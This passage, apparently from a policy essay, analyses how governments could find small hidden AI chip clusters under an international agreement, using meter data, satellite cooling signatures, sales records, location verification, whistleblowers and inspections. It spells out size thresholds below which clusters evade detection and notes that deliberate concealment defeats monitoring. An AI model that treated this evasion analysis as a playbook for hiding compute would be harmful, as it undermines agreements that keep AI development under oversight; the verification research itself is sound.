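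Combining methods works best for ruling out buildings that resemble a cluster in only one way. A restaurant has a lot of cooling for its floor area, but its electrical load falls after closing. A factory that runs pumps around the clock has a flat load but may have little cooling equipment on its roof. Meter data and an aerial photograph could together rule out both.

### Checking a short list

The same test is far more useful when the inspectors already have good reason to suspect a few buildings. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why:

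odds after the test = odds before the test × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

A positive result from a test with 90 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false positive rate multiplies the odds that a building holds a cluster by 90. In the region of a million buildings, those odds start at 1 to 100,000, and a positive result raises them to about 1 to 1,100. If an investigation has produced a list of 50 addresses, five of which hold clusters, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 10 to 1. On average, the test would flag 4.5 of the five clusters and fewer than one of the other 45 buildings.

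That calculation is too optimistic if the list came from records of computer purchases, because many of the innocent addresses would be lawful server rooms. If the false positive rate on such a list were 30 percent, the test would flag 4.5 clusters and 13.5 other buildings, so inspectors would make four visits for each cluster they found. A test with that false positive rate would flag 300,000 buildings if used on the whole region.

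### Koopmanschap and Barten's breaking points

Koopmanschap and Barten have made the most systematic attempt to find the size at which detection fails. They start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be controlled. An enforcement body therefore has three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go only to those sites, and finding chips that are already elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in eight proposals by task and examine how small a facility can become before each policy stops working. They call this size the enforcement breaking point.

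For existing chips, the analysis compares facilities of different sizes with ordinary buildings, using vendors' equipment specifications, building surveys and estimates of the number of data centers. It assumes 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Load | Cooling visible from outside | Customers with similar loads | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Few | Detectable |
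| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centers, plus smelters, chip factories and paper mills | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1,325 to 30,000 data centers, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores | Much harder |
| 100 | 100 kW | Condensers like those on any shop or office | Mid-size businesses in general | No distinctive signature |

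The argument that a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could be detected depends on its cooling equipment being unusually large for the building. A facility of that size fits in about 2,000 square metres but may have a tall array of cooling towers on the ground beside it, unlike the small rooftop towers on some commercial buildings.

Utility records are weaker evidence even at that size. A utility can easily see a steady 10 MW load, but it can't tell from the load alone whether the customer runs AI chips or a paper mill. Nobody has counted the similar data centers at 1 MW, so the paper uses published counts for 0.1 MW and 10 MW as the upper and lower limits of its estimate, which differ by a factor of more than 20.

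Intercepting communications doesn't reliably reveal small clusters either. Chips training a model together exchange large amounts of data, but this traffic stays on the cluster's internal network. An outside observer would see only occasional downloads of data or software, which many businesses also make.

The other two tasks remain more feasible as clusters shrink. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three companies make the fast memory they need, so inspectors can follow new chips from the factory to clusters of any size. Once a chip is in a monitored facility, inspectors can watch it individually. If both tasks succeed, detection matters only when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach unmonitored sites afterwards. The paper concludes that finding existing chips is the task most likely to become unworkable as thresholds fall, but it doesn't recommend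 putting most research there, since progress on the other two may be easier.

Deliberate concealment would make sites of every size harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could then escape notice.

The paper acknowledges that its 10,000-chip figure is uncertain. The only support for it is Clymer's classifier, which shows that detection is possible at that size but not that it is impossible below it, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that no public research describes. The four cluster sizes are also a factor of ten apart, so satellite detection could start to fail at 3,000 chips as easily as at 10,000. This uncertainty matters much less at 100 H100s, because the paper's argument there depends on the equipment looking ordinary, which a sharper camera wouldn't change.

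Two further omissions affect how far the results apply in practice. The paper leaves out legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles, any of which could stop a search before its technical limits do. It also ends with detection, leaving out what a government should do with a list of suspects.

### Tracing chips through sales records

Sales records could help find a small cluster because they track the chips instead of the building. A server with eight H100s costs about $250,000, and somebody has to order, pay for and ship it.

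Using Epoch AI's ownership data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips can already be traced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China, and the rest belong to small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify many of these owners and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips could fill ten sites of 100,000, which satellites would have a good chance of finding, or 10,000 clusters of 100, which they would probably miss. Even when the owner is known, the records may not show which building the chips are in.

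The most optimistic published estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Plan A* is a scenario, intended as a recommendation, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to build AI smarter than humans. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who contributed some of the scenario's text, the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The reasoning is that most chips are in enormous data centers, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as whole power plants produce, and that investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

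Both steps are plausible, but the estimate is a count of chips, and an inspector looking for small clusters has to count sites. Of today's 20.2 million chips, 1.5 percent is about 300,000, enough for 3,000 clusters of 100 chips or nearly 19,000 clusters of 16. Because large data centers hold most of the chips, a government could account for 98.5 percent of chips and still miss most of the small sites.

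The main objection is that many chips have already left the normal sales channels. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing capacity. If the 20.2 million chips are also counted in H100-equivalents, it would be 3.3 percent of them, more than twice the share that the AI Futures Project expects to go missing. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites another estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025.

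This doesn't refute the 98.5 percent figure. A smuggled chip may sit in a large data center that a satellite can find, and under an agreement the Chinese government would be expected to declare it. The stock of chips is also growing quickly. If it were five times larger by 2029, the 660,000 would be only 0.65 percent of the total. But these chips show that customer records can end at the wrong customer, and investigators have documented some very small cases. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, close to the price of one eight-chip server. Thirteen such shipments could supply a cluster of a hundred H100s.

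Ownership can be unclear for large importers too. C4ADS describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-registered company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. The group says its count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low, because it covers six months of government records and includes only chips that the documents name.

Chips could also help report their own location. One common proposal is to time a signal between the chip and a server in a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses such methods as a way to enforce export controls. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts their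 accuracy at about 20 miles at best, and that Nvidia has not said when its own location checks for foreign cloud companies will begin.

A circle with a radius of 20 miles covers about 3,250 square kilometres, twice the area of Greater London. Suppose it contains 100,000 commercial buildings and one missing cluster. Each building has a 1 in 100,000 chance of housing the cluster, the same as if ten clusters were spread among a million buildings, so a physical test would produce as many false alarms per cluster. Inspectors would have only a tenth as many buildings to check, and they would know a cluster was there. But the test would become more reliable only if they had a lead to an address, or at least to a street.

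### People who know about a cluster

Baker and colleagues give people a larger role than satellite images. Their plan for verifying AI agreements has six layers, each meant to provide meaningful evidence on its own. Three layers depend on devices in or near the chips, which still need research before anyone could rely on them against a determined state. The other three (whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies) need much less preparation. The plan includes satellite images and public information only as less robust supplements.

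The plan covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, and its layers that rely on people would probably work less well for smaller projects. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblowing would be, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A cluster of a hundred H100s needs few people. If three people know about it and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 14 percent. With 50 people, the chance would be 92 percent.

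Interviews may not add much to this, because they depend on the same three people. Someone too loyal to report a cluster may also be willing to lie about it. The layers are therefore less independent for a small site than for a large project, for much the same reason that meters and thermal cameras are less independent than they seem.

MIRI also relies on whistleblowers, offering them rewards and legal protection. Its argument is strongest against training a large model across many small sites, which would take tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians to install and maintain the machines. Even if each site had only a one in a thousand chance of producing a report, 20,000 sites would produce about 20 reports. MIRI concludes that such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret. That conclusion doesn't apply to a single cluster of a hundred chips, which might have one technician.

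### Inspections and their costs

Two other measures support MIRI's plan. When the agreement starts, governments would locate a very large share of existing chips and begin tracking them, leaving few for secret use. The United States and China could then demand challenge inspections, either at random or at sites they suspect.

Random inspections would almost never find an isolated small cluster. If inspectors picked 1,000 of the million buildings at random, they would have about a 1 percent chance of finding any of the ten clusters. Inspection is therefore useful for finding a single cluster only if other evidence already points to the building. The large network of small sites would again be easier to find. With 20,000 sites spread over the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, 1,000 random inspections would find three or four on average, and evidence at one might lead to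 the others.

The main objection to inspections is that they intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation and concentrate power. Their proposed safeguards include limiting verification to large-scale computing, which would exclude the clusters discussed here. If physical tests tend to flag the same lawful buildings, inspectors would visit about 4,100 of them to find eight clusters, and some would be clinics or law offices with confidential records on their servers. Such visits have already gone wrong in Sacramento's search for cannabis farms. Requiring specific evidence before each inspection would prevent most of these visits, but any cluster without such evidence would go uninspected.

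Koopmanschap and Barten point out that monitoring also becomes more expensive as the threshold falls, because more people and organisations are able to break the rules. If 1 percent of the 20.2 million chips were in clusters averaging 50 chips, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would add about 4,000 sites to the register, most of them probably at universities and ordinary companies. The 90-day updates in Scher and colleagues' draft would mean about 16,000 filings a year from these sites alone. A large agency could manage that paperwork, but monitoring what 4,000 small sites do with their chips would be much harder.

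Whether searching for the missing clusters is justified depends on how dangerous they are. The AI Futures Project accepts that some chips will go undetected. Astral Codex Ten reports its calculation that a country hiding 1.5 percent of its computing power would need more than a decade to reach the point at which AI rapidly improves itself and gives that country a decisive advantage. The project therefore plans for the world to get what it needs from the agreement before then. MIRI wants to halt dangerous development until it can be done safely, which could take longer, so it has more reason to care about small sites. The two positions converge if chips and algorithms keep improving. The same blog post says that an agreement between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI.

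### From searching to confirming

Once a record or a witness has identified an address, an inspector can check whether that building's physical signatures fit the lead, rather than use signatures to search a million buildings for a possible cluster.

Suppose a distributor's records show a delivery of 13 H100 servers, with 104 chips, to a former workshop. At full rating, the servers would draw 133 kW and need about 38 tons of cooling. With a PUE of 1.3, the building would draw about 172 kW and use up to 126,000 kWh a month. Real training draws less than the full rating, so a bill for 90,000 kWh would still be consistent with the delivery. An inspector can compare these figures with the meter, the equipment on the roof, and the building's electricity use before the delivery.

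A measurement can also count against the lead. If the workshop used only 5,000 kWh last month, its average load was under 7 kW. The accelerators and processors in 13 servers would draw more than that even when idle, before counting fans and memory. The servers were therefore not running there all month, though they may be in storage, switched off or somewhere else. A negative result like this is hard to get from a regional search because there is no prediction to test.

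If the building does draw 172 kW, a cold store could still explain it. Checking one building for a cold store takes a phone call or a look at a business register, but checking 10,000 would be a large project. With only one building to check, short-range instruments such as microphones also become practical, and HotSat-2 could photograph the roof on every clear night.

A delivery record that includes an address may also strengthen an agency's legal position. The zip-code requests in Sacramento lacked this kind of evidence. With it, an agency could ask for one customer's readings instead of a city's. The record could also support a warrant to enter the building, where an inspector could count the servers and check their serial numbers against the register.
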